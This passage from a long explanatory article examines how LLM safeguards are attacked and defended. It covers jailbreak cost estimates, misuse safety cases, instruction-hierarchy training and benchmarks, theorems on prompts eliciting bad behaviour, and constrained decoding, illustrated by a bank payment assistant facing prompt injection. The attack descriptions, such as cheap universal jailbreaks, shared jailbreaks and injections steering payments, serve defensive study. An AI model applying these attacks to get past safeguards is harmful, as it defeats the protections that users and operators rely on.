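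They also give a stricter estimate for an attacker who wants one jailbreak and needs to be confident it is reliable. This attacker screens candidates cheaply, then confirms each promising one on about 100 requests. The estimate also gives less weight to jailbreaks that are near copies of one another, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same trick than one of ten different tricks. In the cyber domain, a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $24 by the simple average, $206 by the stricter method, and $954 if the attacker skips the screening. The models rank in the same order under all three methods even though the dollar amounts differ, so the figures are much better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

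Timm and colleagues calculated the $14,000 figure differently, using the rule of three, because the search found no jailbreaks to divide the cost by. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of all such combinations are, and a random search would have to try at least 333 on average to find one. This gives the same lower bound, $14,200, wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The bound seems to reflect the size of the search more than anything about the individual models.

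The figure bounds the average cost of a random search. The technical report words it as a minimum price, but some searches succeed early and cost less. If the average is $14,200, an attacker who spends only $1,420 has about a 10% chance of success.

FAR.AI states in the announcement that its result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety". The main reason is that every attack was static. The team left out methods that query a model repeatedly and adapt to its answers, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. According to Timm and colleagues, such methods can work especially well on the best-defended models, where static attacks often stop making progress. The test is therefore least informative about the models that passed it. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, acknowledges in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard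 is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

The automatic grading is another reason for caution. The grader missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers judged successful and wrongly flagged 2.3% of those they judged failures. At those rates, an attack that worked on 80% of requests would score about 62% and would not count as universal. The reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, so the grader's miss rate on those companies' models is unknown.

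Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models that have appeared since July. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, which for chemical weapons requests was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. These rates don't contradict FAR.AI's counts of zero universal attacks, because an attack can work on a few requests without being universal. The rates also can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures.

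An attack's price also doesn't measure what the attacker gets for the money. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were relevant and detailed, but not that they were accurate. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

### From cost to acceptable risk

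A developer that accepts that jailbreaks exist can still argue that its model is safe enough to release, if breaking the safeguards takes more resources than likely attackers will commit. Developers usually present this argument as a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses this definition and describes two kinds of case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model can't give dangerous help or, once it can, that mitigations prevent the misuse.

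Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out an argument from mitigations for a hypothetical developer. They want to show that the assistant's contribution to expected harm stays below a threshold. In outline, the argument has five premises:

1. Real attackers would need at least as much time to get past the safeguards as a red team does.
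2. Few attackers are willing to invest that much time, so the expected harm is low.
3. If the cost of breaking the safeguards falls after release, the developer will notice.
4. The developer will then fix the safeguards or restrict access before the risk crosses the threshold.
5. The assistant doesn't add comparable risk in any other way, and the safeguards stay in place.

The link between time and harm is what they call an uplift model. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the probability that a novice succeeds in causing large-scale harm after working for time $t$ with an unprotected assistant. Let $Q$ be the number of harmful requests they make per day, and $E(r)$ the total time they spend evading safeguards to get $r$ requests answered. With safeguards, the probability of success satisfies

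$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

In other words, the novice makes the same progress but more slowly. If a project takes 100 requests at 10 a day, and evading the safeguards takes 20 days in total, the novice has the same chance of success after 30 days that they would otherwise have had after 10. Anyone who gives up before then never gets that far. The expected annual harm is

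$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\, f(t)\, dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the average damage from a successful one, and $f$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The uplift is this figure minus the harm expected if the developer had not released the assistant.

**Do attackers need as long as the red team?** Clymer and colleagues ask for a red team that is more skilled than the average novice, has at least the same resources, earns large sums for breaking the safeguards, and works on a representative set of harmful requests. A static test doesn't meet this standard. Even without that problem, FAR.AI's dollar figures would not answer the question, because Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a bound of $14,200 is within that budget. The argument does not cover better-funded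 attackers, because the developer relies on expert judgment that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices.

**Attackers share methods.** $E(r)$ keeps rising for an attacker who has to find a new trick for every request. With a universal jailbreak, it rises once and then stays nearly flat. If someone else has already posted the jailbreak online, it is close to zero from the start. The person who found the jailbreak may be a hobbyist with no harmful intentions, so malicious people can use a method that few of them would have spent the time to find.

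Attackers share techniques often enough to matter. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find the components of some successful jailbreaks by searching for about fifteen minutes. General know-how also helps. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations of techniques were universal, compared with 77% of those chosen by one experienced red-teamer. Advice about which techniques to combine could therefore reduce the number of combinations an attacker has to try by a factor of about twelve.

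Clymer and colleagues anticipate this. The developer they describe keeps testing after release, lets its red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, and pays outsiders a bounty for reporting them. This is a reasonable answer to jailbreaks that are published or for sale, but not to one that circulates in a small private group.

Automation lowers the cost of an attack. A measurement in expert hours assumes that an expert has to do the work. Human contestants still beat the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' experiments, but FAR.AI's random search needed no expertise once the toolkit existed, and its price depends on what a model's developer charges per token. If that charge halves, the cost of a jailbreak halves too, even though the safeguard hasn't changed. Adaptive attacks are also becoming automatic. Timm and colleagues list several methods that their leaderboard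 leaves out, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which Davies and colleagues published in 2026. A safety case based on last year's cost therefore needs a new measurement by a red team with the latest tools.

Developers can patch jailbreaks and ban accounts, which favours the defender. An adaptive search involves many failed attempts, and each one can draw attention to the account. The safety case accounts for this. Red-teamers keep their accounts during the main test, but the evaluators add the time a real attacker would need to replace each account that would have been banned. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks. FAR.AI's prices cover only the use of the model, so they may understate what it costs to attack a company that bans aggressively. Bans do much less against someone who already has a working jailbreak.

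A developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about. In the example safety case, the developer updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours, using attacks that the output classifier caught, that people reported online, or that came in through the bounty. An attack that the output classifier misses and nobody reports doesn't get into this process. Some developers are also slow to fix attacks that are already public. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI study, found that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The UK AI Security Institute also points out that a developer that has released a model's weights can't patch the copies other people run.

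An attacker can also use another company's assistant. The uplift model compares the world with and without one particular assistant, so Fable 5 could have a sound safety case even if someone it refused gets the same help from Grok 4.5.

Clymer and colleagues give their developer a month to respond. When they simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice's project takes a long time even with full help. That result depends on example parameters, and they describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They write that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose each one to err toward overstating the risk.

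The argument is therefore most convincing for slow projects that need many requests to a hosted, closely monitored model. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale, because one refund promise from its assistant is enough to cause harm, and a patch the following month would not undo it.

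## System prompts: instructions the model may not follow

The bank's system prompt instructs the assistant never to promise a refund. This instruction can only change the scores of the tokens that might come next. Suppose a reply has begun with "We" and only three tokens could follow, of which only "will" would lead to a promise. The table gives invented scores, with the temperature at 1.

| Text before the reply | "will" | "can't" | "understand" | Probability of "will" |
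|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's question | 3 | 2 | 1 | 66.5% |
| System prompt, then the question | −3 | 4 | 1 | 0.09% |
| System prompt, the question, then a further argument from the customer | 4 | 4 | 1 | 49% |

The bank's sentence lowers the score of "will" by 8 points relative to "can't", and the customer's argument adds 7 back. A change of $c$ points multiplies the odds between two tokens by $e^c$, no matter who wrote the text that caused it. In a real model the effects of two texts don't just add up, because every layer processes them together, but the last step still converts points to odds in the same way.

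"Will" never reaches zero in the table, and it couldn't in a real model either. Most current models rescale the final vector to a roughly fixed length before they compute the scores, so the gap between the highest and lowest score stays below some limit $R$ for every input. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, each token then has a probability of at least

$$\frac{e^{-R/T}}{V}.$$

For $R=30$, $T=1$ and $V=100{,}000$, this minimum probability is about one in $10^{18}$. If the software doesn't drop low-ranked tokens, no instruction can lower a token's probability below that minimum, so a system prompt can't guarantee a property with $\delta=0$ unless every possible string of tokens satisfies it.

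A ten-token promise with every token at the floor would have a probability of $10^{-180}$, so this argument alone is no cause for alarm. The danger comes when an attacker's text raises the probability again, as in the table's third row.

### Training models to rank their instructions

The provider's software adds tags that mark which parts of the input are the system prompt, the user's message and tool output, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). The tags are also part of the input, and the model gives the system prompt priority over the user's message only to the extent that training has taught it to.

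Developers call the ranking they train for the instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's version, system text from OpenAI itself comes first, followed by text from the developer (here the bank), the user and finally tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it exactly, as a procedure that starts with the set $S_0$ of all possible replies and goes through the sources in order of rank. If $A_i$ is the set of replies that source $i$ would accept, then

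$$S_i = S_{i-1}\cap A_i, \quad\text{unless nothing is left, in which case}\quad S_i = S_{i-1}.$$

If the customer asks for an answer in French, the model should pick a reply that satisfies both the bank and the customer. No reply can satisfy both if the customer demands a promise of a refund, so the model should ignore that demand. A program that computed which replies satisfy the bank and which satisfy the customer would give the bank a guarantee. A language model doesn't compute this, and training only makes replies that fit the bank's rule more probable.

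Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow high-priority instructions, such as never revealing a particular PIN, when lower-priority messages conflicted with them. A second model wrote each conflicting message and revised it after seeing GPT-5-Mini's reply. A short program checked whether each reply followed the high-priority instruction, and GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when it did. Its average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The training also included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones. Leaving these out raised robustness slightly, to 95.7%, but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 95.0% to 83.1%. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports that training models to reason about which instruction has priority improved their results in conflict tests by about 20 percentage points.

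Guo and colleagues also ran an adaptive test in which 127 paid workers could keep refining their attacks. Workers who broke a given combination of model and task type split a bounty, usually $510. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, or 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the replies. The workers averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained version, so attacks had become harder to find. But the rules were simple ones that a program could check, and such rules are much easier to follow than "never promise a refund". When the researchers trained another model to attack the trained version, the attacker's success rate kept rising during training.

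### Results across models

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, five times each. In some scenarios the user asked for something the system prompt ruled out. In others the user's request was harmless, and the conflicting instruction came in a tool's output. A selection of their results shows how much depends on the model:

| Model | Kept to the system prompt against the user | Kept to the user's task against a tool's output |
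|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The kind of rule also mattered. Models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. On a shared set of conflicts, better wording raised compliance from 78.3% for a plain statement of the rule to 93.2% for a version that closed loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Prescribing the exact refusal as well lowered the score to 85.0%, though a reply then had to meet two requirements to pass.

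McCauley and colleagues built the conflicts from templates and did not revise them when a model resisted, so Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score covers only a fixed set of attacks. The same model gave way to 17.8% of single injection attempts in the graphical-interface test that VentureBeat reported.

A high score also doesn't show that the model gives any special weight to the system prompt, because the bank's instruction might just be easier to follow than the customer's. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) separates these explanations with a control that puts both instructions in the user's message. Across 41 conflicts, Gemma-4-31B followed the system instruction more often than the control predicted, by 45 percentage points. Two Llama models followed it less often than predicted, by 29 and 26 points, so putting a rule in the system prompt seems to have made them less likely to follow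 it.

Newer commercial models score much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. It also withstood 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in third-party material, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker.

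This is real progress, but OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so an attacker with a different approach might do better. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search did so against prompting defences that had looked strong in static tests. At a success rate of 0.21% per query, about 330 independent attempts would give an attacker a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. For jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a stricter measure that counts the model as successful only if it withstands all $n$ attempts, which is closer to the situation a defender faces.

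### Can a long enough prompt draw out any behaviour?

These results leave open whether more training could eventually make a system prompt secure. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that it could not, unless it removed the unwanted behaviour altogether. They give every sentence a score between −1 (bad) and +1 (good) for some behaviour, and show that a suitable prompt can bring a model's average score close to a negative number $\gamma$, or lower. The proof has three premises:

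1. The model's distribution over texts is a mixture $P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$ of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one, with $\alpha > 0$.
2. The bad component stays bad. Its average score is at most $\gamma$ after any prompt.
3. The components stay distinguishable. However long a text from $P_-$ has become, its next sentence is still more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by at least $\beta$ on average in natural logarithms.

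The rest is Bayes' rule. The model's weight on $P_-$ starts at $\alpha$, and each sentence typical of $P_-$ multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly $e^\beta$. After enough of these sentences, the model behaves almost exactly like $P_-$. To bring the score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough. With $\alpha$ at two in a billion, $\beta=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about five sentences. Because $\alpha$ enters through its logarithm, training that made the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences.

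Wolf and colleagues summarise the theorem as covering any behaviour the model shows with non-zero probability, but a non-zero probability is not enough to satisfy the theorem's premises. Suppose a model ignores its input and promises a refund in one sentence out of every billion, at random. No prompt can make that promise more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because the model has no component that keeps making promises sentence after sentence.

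Real models easily meet the first premise, because any distribution can be split in two, but nobody knows how to extract the two components and test the other premises. As a substitute for $P_-$, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to show the negative side of traits such as agreeableness. Text sampled from this copy turned the ordinary chat model's behaviour negative within a few sentences. This result supports the mechanism for personality traits in a 2023 model, but it is weaker evidence about dangerous requests to a model trained against attackers. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (2026) offers further evidence that context can overcome an instruction. It set instructions against contrary patterns in the text, and every model tested shifted toward the pattern. Reasoning delayed the shift but did not eliminate it.

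A second theorem deals with system prompts, which Wolf and colleagues call aligning prompts. It says that a misaligning prompt still exists when an aligning prompt $s_0$ comes first, and that a sufficient length is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}+\log 4\right)+\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|s_0|+\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}}+1 .$$

Here $|s_0|$ is the number of sentences in the aligning prompt, $\beta'$ limits how far apart the components can be, and $\sigma$ limits how much the gap varies. The theorem assumes that $s_0$ is a random sample from the well-behaved component, and it holds with probability $1-\delta$. The bank's prompt isn't a random sample, and its staff may have tried a hundred wordings and kept the best, which could be among the exceptions that $\delta$ allows. Therefore, Wolf and colleagues have not proved that every system prompt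 fails.

The formula doesn't show that system prompts protect the model either. With the values estimated for Llama 2 ($\beta=20$, $\beta'=30$, $\sigma^2=50$), the same $\alpha$ as before and $\delta=0.1$, a ten-sentence system prompt raises the sufficient length from about one sentence to about 21. The theorem guarantees only that some attack of that length exists, so a much shorter one may work too. In the experiment, Llama 2's default system prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence.

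### Instructions and data in the same vectors

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) instead argue from the architecture. They want the model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse or to use a tool, to depend only on what the untrusted text means. An assistant violates this property if it refuses a request but grants it when someone appends a meaningless string of characters.

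Their theorem assumes that untrusted text enters the computation that produces these decisions. This holds for standard language models, since the vector that determines the next token draws on everything before it. It also assumes that the model can tell who wrote a text only from vectors of a kind that trusted and untrusted text share. The best possible guess is then wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV}),$$

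where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the error is 5%. The last premise is that people can encode the same request in an unlimited number of ways, while training covers only finitely many. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared computation can guarantee the property for every input.

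The proof depends mostly on its last premise, which is true of models that rely on training alone. The premise implies that correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on a new encoding, which is also the basic limit of testing. But the proof's conclusion that the property fails on some untested input doesn't follow, because the model might handle that input correctly. For example, a model with the standard architecture that refuses every request satisfies the property. The argument also doesn't rule out a proof about a particular model's weights, as opposed to its training examples.

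The premise about shared vectors is plausible but not established. Before the first layer, the word "the" has the same vector whether the bank or the customer wrote it. In later layers, the context changes the vectors, and Pant and colleagues have to assume that the distributions still overlap. They measured a moderate distance between public system prompts and user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B, but two distributions can be close together without overlapping. In their test of five attack techniques, both models refused every time. Earlier work that they cite provides better evidence, since meaningless strings turned refusals into compliance on several models.

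The theorem does not apply to systems in which separate software makes the control decisions. If the bank's payment system decided on refunds without input from the assistant, no message to the assistant could authorise a refund, though the assistant could still promise one.

### Ordinary customers

Most customers aren't trying to defeat the assistant, and for them a system prompt is worth using. It adds some text to each request and needs no access to the model's internals. When users' requests didn't conflict with the system prompt, the models McCauley and colleagues tested behaved correctly 96.6% of the time on average. With a safety policy in its system prompt, Guo and colleagues' trained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of difficult conversations, compared with 6.6% for the original GPT-5-Mini. The two models were about equally helpful.

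The bank can measure how well its prompt works by drawing a random sample of conversations, counting those that promise a refund and calculating an upper bound on the rate. It can estimate the false refusal rate from the same sample. The bank should use its own traffic because developers often choose hard cases for published tests. OpenAI, for example, warns that the error rates on its challenging prompts do not represent average traffic.

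The result is a statistical estimate for ordinary inputs, the fourth of the five grades. Nobody has proved a useful upper bound on the probability that a system prompt fails when an attacker chooses the input. The estimate also applies only to one prompt on one model. If the bank moved from GPT 5.4 to Qwen 3 235B, the same prompt could have a very different error rate, so the bank would have to measure it again.

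## Decoding constraints: proofs about the form of the output

A decoding constraint sets the probability of some tokens to exactly zero, whereas a system prompt can only make a forbidden reply unlikely. Decoding constraints therefore give the strongest guarantee of the four kinds of control, because it is certain and holds for every input. But the guarantee covers the narrowest property, since it applies only to the form of the output.

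### The masking algorithm

The operator first chooses a set $L$ of valid outputs, such as all texts that fit a particular JSON format. This set is the specification. The decoder then builds the output one token at a time, where $w$ is the text so far:

1. The model computes a probability $p(v\mid w)$ for every token $v$, given the prompt and $w$.
2. A program called the checker finds the set $A(w)$ of tokens after which some continuation would still give a text in $L$. The end marker is in $A(w)$ only if $w$ is already in $L$.
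3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero. This step is called masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

$$q(v\mid w)=\frac{p(v\mid w)}{\sum_{t\in A(w)}p(t\mid w)}\quad\text{for } v\in A(w).$$

5. It draws a token from $q$. If the token is the end marker, it returns $w$. Otherwise it adds the token to $w$ and goes back to step 1.

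A decoder is sound if every output it returns is in $L$. It is complete if it never blocks a token that could still lead to a valid output. A dead end is an unfinished text that no continuation can make valid. If the only valid outputs are "yes" and "no", then "ye" can still become valid, but "yo" is a dead end.

To prove soundness, suppose $L$ contains at least one text. Then the empty text has a valid completion, and step 2 preserves this property, because the decoder adds a token only if a valid completion still exists. At least one token is therefore always available. The decoder returns a text only after drawing the end marker, which it can draw only when the text is in $L$, so every text it returns is in $L$.

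The prompt affects only the probabilities in step 1, and the proof requires only that they are above zero. The proof therefore holds for every prompt, including one written by an adaptive attacker who can see the weights, and even for a model trained to break the rule.

The proof depends on some details of the software. If the program drops low-ranked tokens before masking, it may drop every valid one and have nothing left to draw. If it stops at a length limit, the text may be incomplete, and the program has to discard it. The algorithm also relies on the model writing from left to right. Diffusion language models choose tokens for several positions at once. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) shows how masking each position separately can then go wrong. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers,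 so a full stop is allowed in either position, but a model that picks one for both writes "..". The paper's method avoids this by sampling all the positions jointly.

### A payment of at most £100

Suppose the bank now lets its assistant pay bills. The payment software acts only on a command that the assistant writes under a decoding constraint. The command must be either "none" or "pay" followed by one of the customer's three saved payees (landlord, electric or sam) and a whole number of pounds from 1 to 100. There are 301 valid commands.

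| Command so far | What the mask allows next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | The start of "pay" or "none" |
| pay | A space, then the start of one of the three names |
| pay landlord 1 | Any digit, "00", or the end marker |
| pay landlord 10 | "0" or the end marker |
| pay landlord 20 | The end marker |
| pay landlord 100 | The end marker |

Suppose a prompt injection in a payment reference pushes the model toward paying £1,000. After "pay landlord 100", the model might give another zero a probability of 98% and the end marker 1%. The mask removes every option except the end marker, whose probability becomes 100%, so the command stays at £100.

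No attacker can make this assistant pay more than £100 in one command, pay someone who isn't on the list, or issue a different kind of command. But an attacker can still influence which of the 301 valid commands the model writes. For example, a listed payee named Sam could plant an injection that gets the assistant to pay him £100 when the customer asked it to pay £35 to the electricity company. An attacker could also get the assistant to write "none" when the rent is due.

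The mask also limits only one command at a time, so ten commands could move £1,000. The bank can prevent this with ordinary software that adds up the day's payments. It also has to protect the list, because an attacker who can add a payee gets around the constraint. The grammar has to match the payment system too. If the number in the grammar is meant as pounds but the payment system treats it as hundreds of pounds, the proof still holds, but the limit is £10,000 per command.

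Decoding constraints cannot enforce a rule that the amount must come from the customer's message, not from a payment reference, because "pay sam 100" is the same text wherever the number came from. Enforcing the rule requires limits on what an agent may do with data.

### From lists to program behaviour

The payment command is simple enough for a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and a table of the tokens that lead from one state to another. One state might mean "the payee is complete and the amount so far is 10". A text is valid if its tokens lead from the starting state to an accepting state. Before generation starts, the checker can work out which states still have a path to an accepting one, so it can then find the mask by looking up the current state. Dang and Ermon use automata for function calls, which are similar to the bank's commands.

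An automaton with a fixed number of states can't match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it can only count open brackets up to a fixed limit. A context-free grammar can describe such nesting. Its checker keeps a stack of the open brackets, so it allows a closing bracket after "(1" but not after "1". Context-free grammars cover JSON and most of the syntax of programming languages.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a general tool for constraints that depend on what a program does as well as how it is written. In the paper's introductory example, the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", the tool blocks another plus sign, because the sum would then contain the even number 2. It allows another 2, because the model could go on to write "1+221". The tool builds a finite description of every program that the text so far could become,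 then applies user-written functions to remove the programs that break the rule. Generation continues if any program is left.

This question is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every constraint. It can be undecidable even when checking a finished program is easy. Nagy and colleagues therefore separate the two checks. A decoder that tests each finished text before returning it is sound even if the checker sometimes lets it reach a dead end, but it may return nothing.

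One of their experiments used 72 programming tasks in TypeScript, a language that checks whether values have the right type, and ran each task at five temperatures. CodeLlama-13B, a fairly small and old model, produced code that compiled in 259 of 360 runs without constraints and in 319 with type constraints. Constrained runs can fail because they run out of time or tokens before completing a valid program. The model alone took 81 milliseconds per token, and the checks added between 107 and 173. An attacker who wants to disrupt a service could target dead ends and slow checks, since soundness doesn't guarantee that the user gets an answer.

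*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya et al., 2026) extends the approach to errors in C programs that depend on the values of variables, such as dividing by a variable that might be zero. It translates the unfinished program into logical formulas and uses an automated solver to check whether a safe completion exists. The operator chooses what happens if the solver runs out of time. In conservative mode, the decoder blocks the token, which preserves soundness but may also block safe programs. In speculative mode, it accepts the token, and a later check may settle whether the program is safe.

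The experiments used speculative mode with a limit of five seconds per check, and about a quarter of the checks timed out. The prototype couldn't replace earlier tokens when a later check failed. In some programs, once the model wrote an asterisk to read from a pointer it hadn't tested, nothing it wrote afterwards could make the program safe. Against an attacker, the operator needs to use conservative mode or discard any program whose final check doesn't succeed.

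Even then, the result depends on the quality of the rules. Maghera and colleagues describe writing them by hand as "highly susceptible to human error". They also left out a full model of computer memory to reduce solving time, so their tool can't guarantee that a C program is free of memory errors in general.

### Is the checker correct?

The soundness proof assumes that the checker computes $A(w)$ correctly, which is hard to do quickly. A grammar is defined over units such as words, numbers and brackets, and a model's tokens don't line up with them. One token may contain part of the word "true", and another two closing brackets. The checker must also account for the whole vocabulary at every step. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) timed a tool that tests each token separately and found that it took 3 to 15 seconds per token on grammars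 for programming languages. The paper's own tool, GreatGramma, took 5 to 32 milliseconds because it prepares tables in advance.

Optimisations like these can introduce bugs. Park and colleagues found that SynCode, an earlier tool, sometimes masked valid tokens. XGrammar, another widely used tool, failed to process their Java grammar and crashed or went into an infinite loop on the Python and Go grammars. These faults make a tool incomplete or unusable, but they don't let an invalid output through.

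Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, found a more serious kind of bug in GreatGramma itself. Their paper, accepted in November 2026 for a January conference, gives what they believe is the first machine-checked proof that a grammar-constrained decoding algorithm is correct from end to end. They wrote the algorithm and the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. While trying to prove that the published design split text into units correctly, they found a case where it didn't. If a unit was defined as any number of "ab" pairs followed by a final "a", the design let the model stop after "ab", in the middle of the unit. They corrected the design and proved the new version sound and complete, meaning that after any text that has a valid completion, the checker allows exactly the tokens that keep a valid completion possible,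 and it allows the end marker exactly when the text is valid.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- Every single character is also a token, so the model can write any text.
- No unit of the grammar is empty.
- The components that split the text into units and parse it have no dead ends of their own.
- The grammar has a whitespace character that always ends the unit before it and that the parser ignores.

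The last assumption matters most because, if the model can always insert a space between two units, the checker has to look only a short way ahead to determine what is possible. The assumption may fail for languages like Python, where indentation has meaning. *Weave of Formal Thought* (Bouayad, 2026) describes a decoder that does handle Python's indentation, and presents it as sound and complete under standard assumptions about the grammar.

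Bhat and colleagues proved their assumptions for a simple version of JSON. Anyone who uses another grammar has to prove them again for that grammar. The theorem also covers only the Lean program, part of which the researchers wrote for clarity rather than speed, so it doesn't cover the faster tools that companies run.

The evidence for those tools comes from tests. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including their own, in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*. They left out SynCode because it rejected too many correct tokens. Most of the five scored above 99%, but one scored about 67% on SQL, a database language, because it rejected a common construction. Some of the remaining errors occurred when a model's vocabulary split one character across several tokens.

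These scores are weaker evidence of security than they seem, because all the Java, Go and SQL samples were valid programs, so a tool that never blocked anything would have scored 100% on them. Only the JSON test included invalid samples, 2,072 of them alongside 1,337 valid ones. The four tools that completed it scored at least 99.6%, which is reassuring, but a score on a fixed set of samples is not a guarantee. A bank that relies on masking to limit payments should also have its payment software check each command separately, and that check is easy to write for a format with 301 valid commands.

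### How masking changes the model's choices

Masking guarantees that the output is valid, but it can make some valid outputs far more likely than they should be. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, where the valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If a model assigns equal probability to both digits at every step, each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the model starts with 0 half the time and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

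To avoid the distortion, the decoder would have to consider how likely each token is to lead to a valid output. Let $h(w)$ be the probability that the model, without any mask, would turn the text $w$ into a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correct probability of the next token as

$$p(v\mid w)\,\frac{h(wv)}{h(w)}.$$

In the example, $h$ is 17/32 at the start and 1/16 after a first digit of 0, so the correct probability of starting with 0 is $\frac12\times\frac{1/16}{17/32}=\frac1{17}$. Masking depends only on whether $h(wv)$ is zero. Computing $h$ exactly requires summing the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is infeasible for real grammars.

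One approximate correction samples repeatedly and adjusts the probabilities as it goes, which can take up to 20 times as long as plain masking. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to estimate $h$ from information the checker already has. By a standard measure, this brought the distribution on average four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. The correction only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so it doesn't affect soundness.

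Distortion matters for security because a mask can remove the model's usual way of refusing. Suppose an injection asks for a payment to Sam, and the model gives "I" (as in "I can't do that") a probability of 97%, "pay" 2% and "none" 1%. The mask removes "I", and the probability of "pay" rises from 2% to 67%. Without "none" in the format, it would rise to 100%. Correcting the distribution wouldn't bring the refusal back, because "I can't do that" isn't a valid command. The bank needs to include a way to decline in the format, such as "none", and test how often the model uses it.

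A constraint can also make results worse if it doesn't match what the user wants. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) examines this problem in detail. In the TypeScript experiment, a grammar without type constraints reduced the number of runs that compiled from 259 to 236. Nagy and colleagues think the number fell because their grammar covered only part of the language and blocked other programs that would have compiled.

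### Why no grammar defines harm

The soundness proof works for any set $L$, so in principle $L$ could be the set of harmless replies. If replies have a maximum length, this set is finite, so some finite automaton accepts exactly those replies. But nobody knows how to construct it, because that would require sorting the possible replies into harmless and harmful, and there are far too many to go through.

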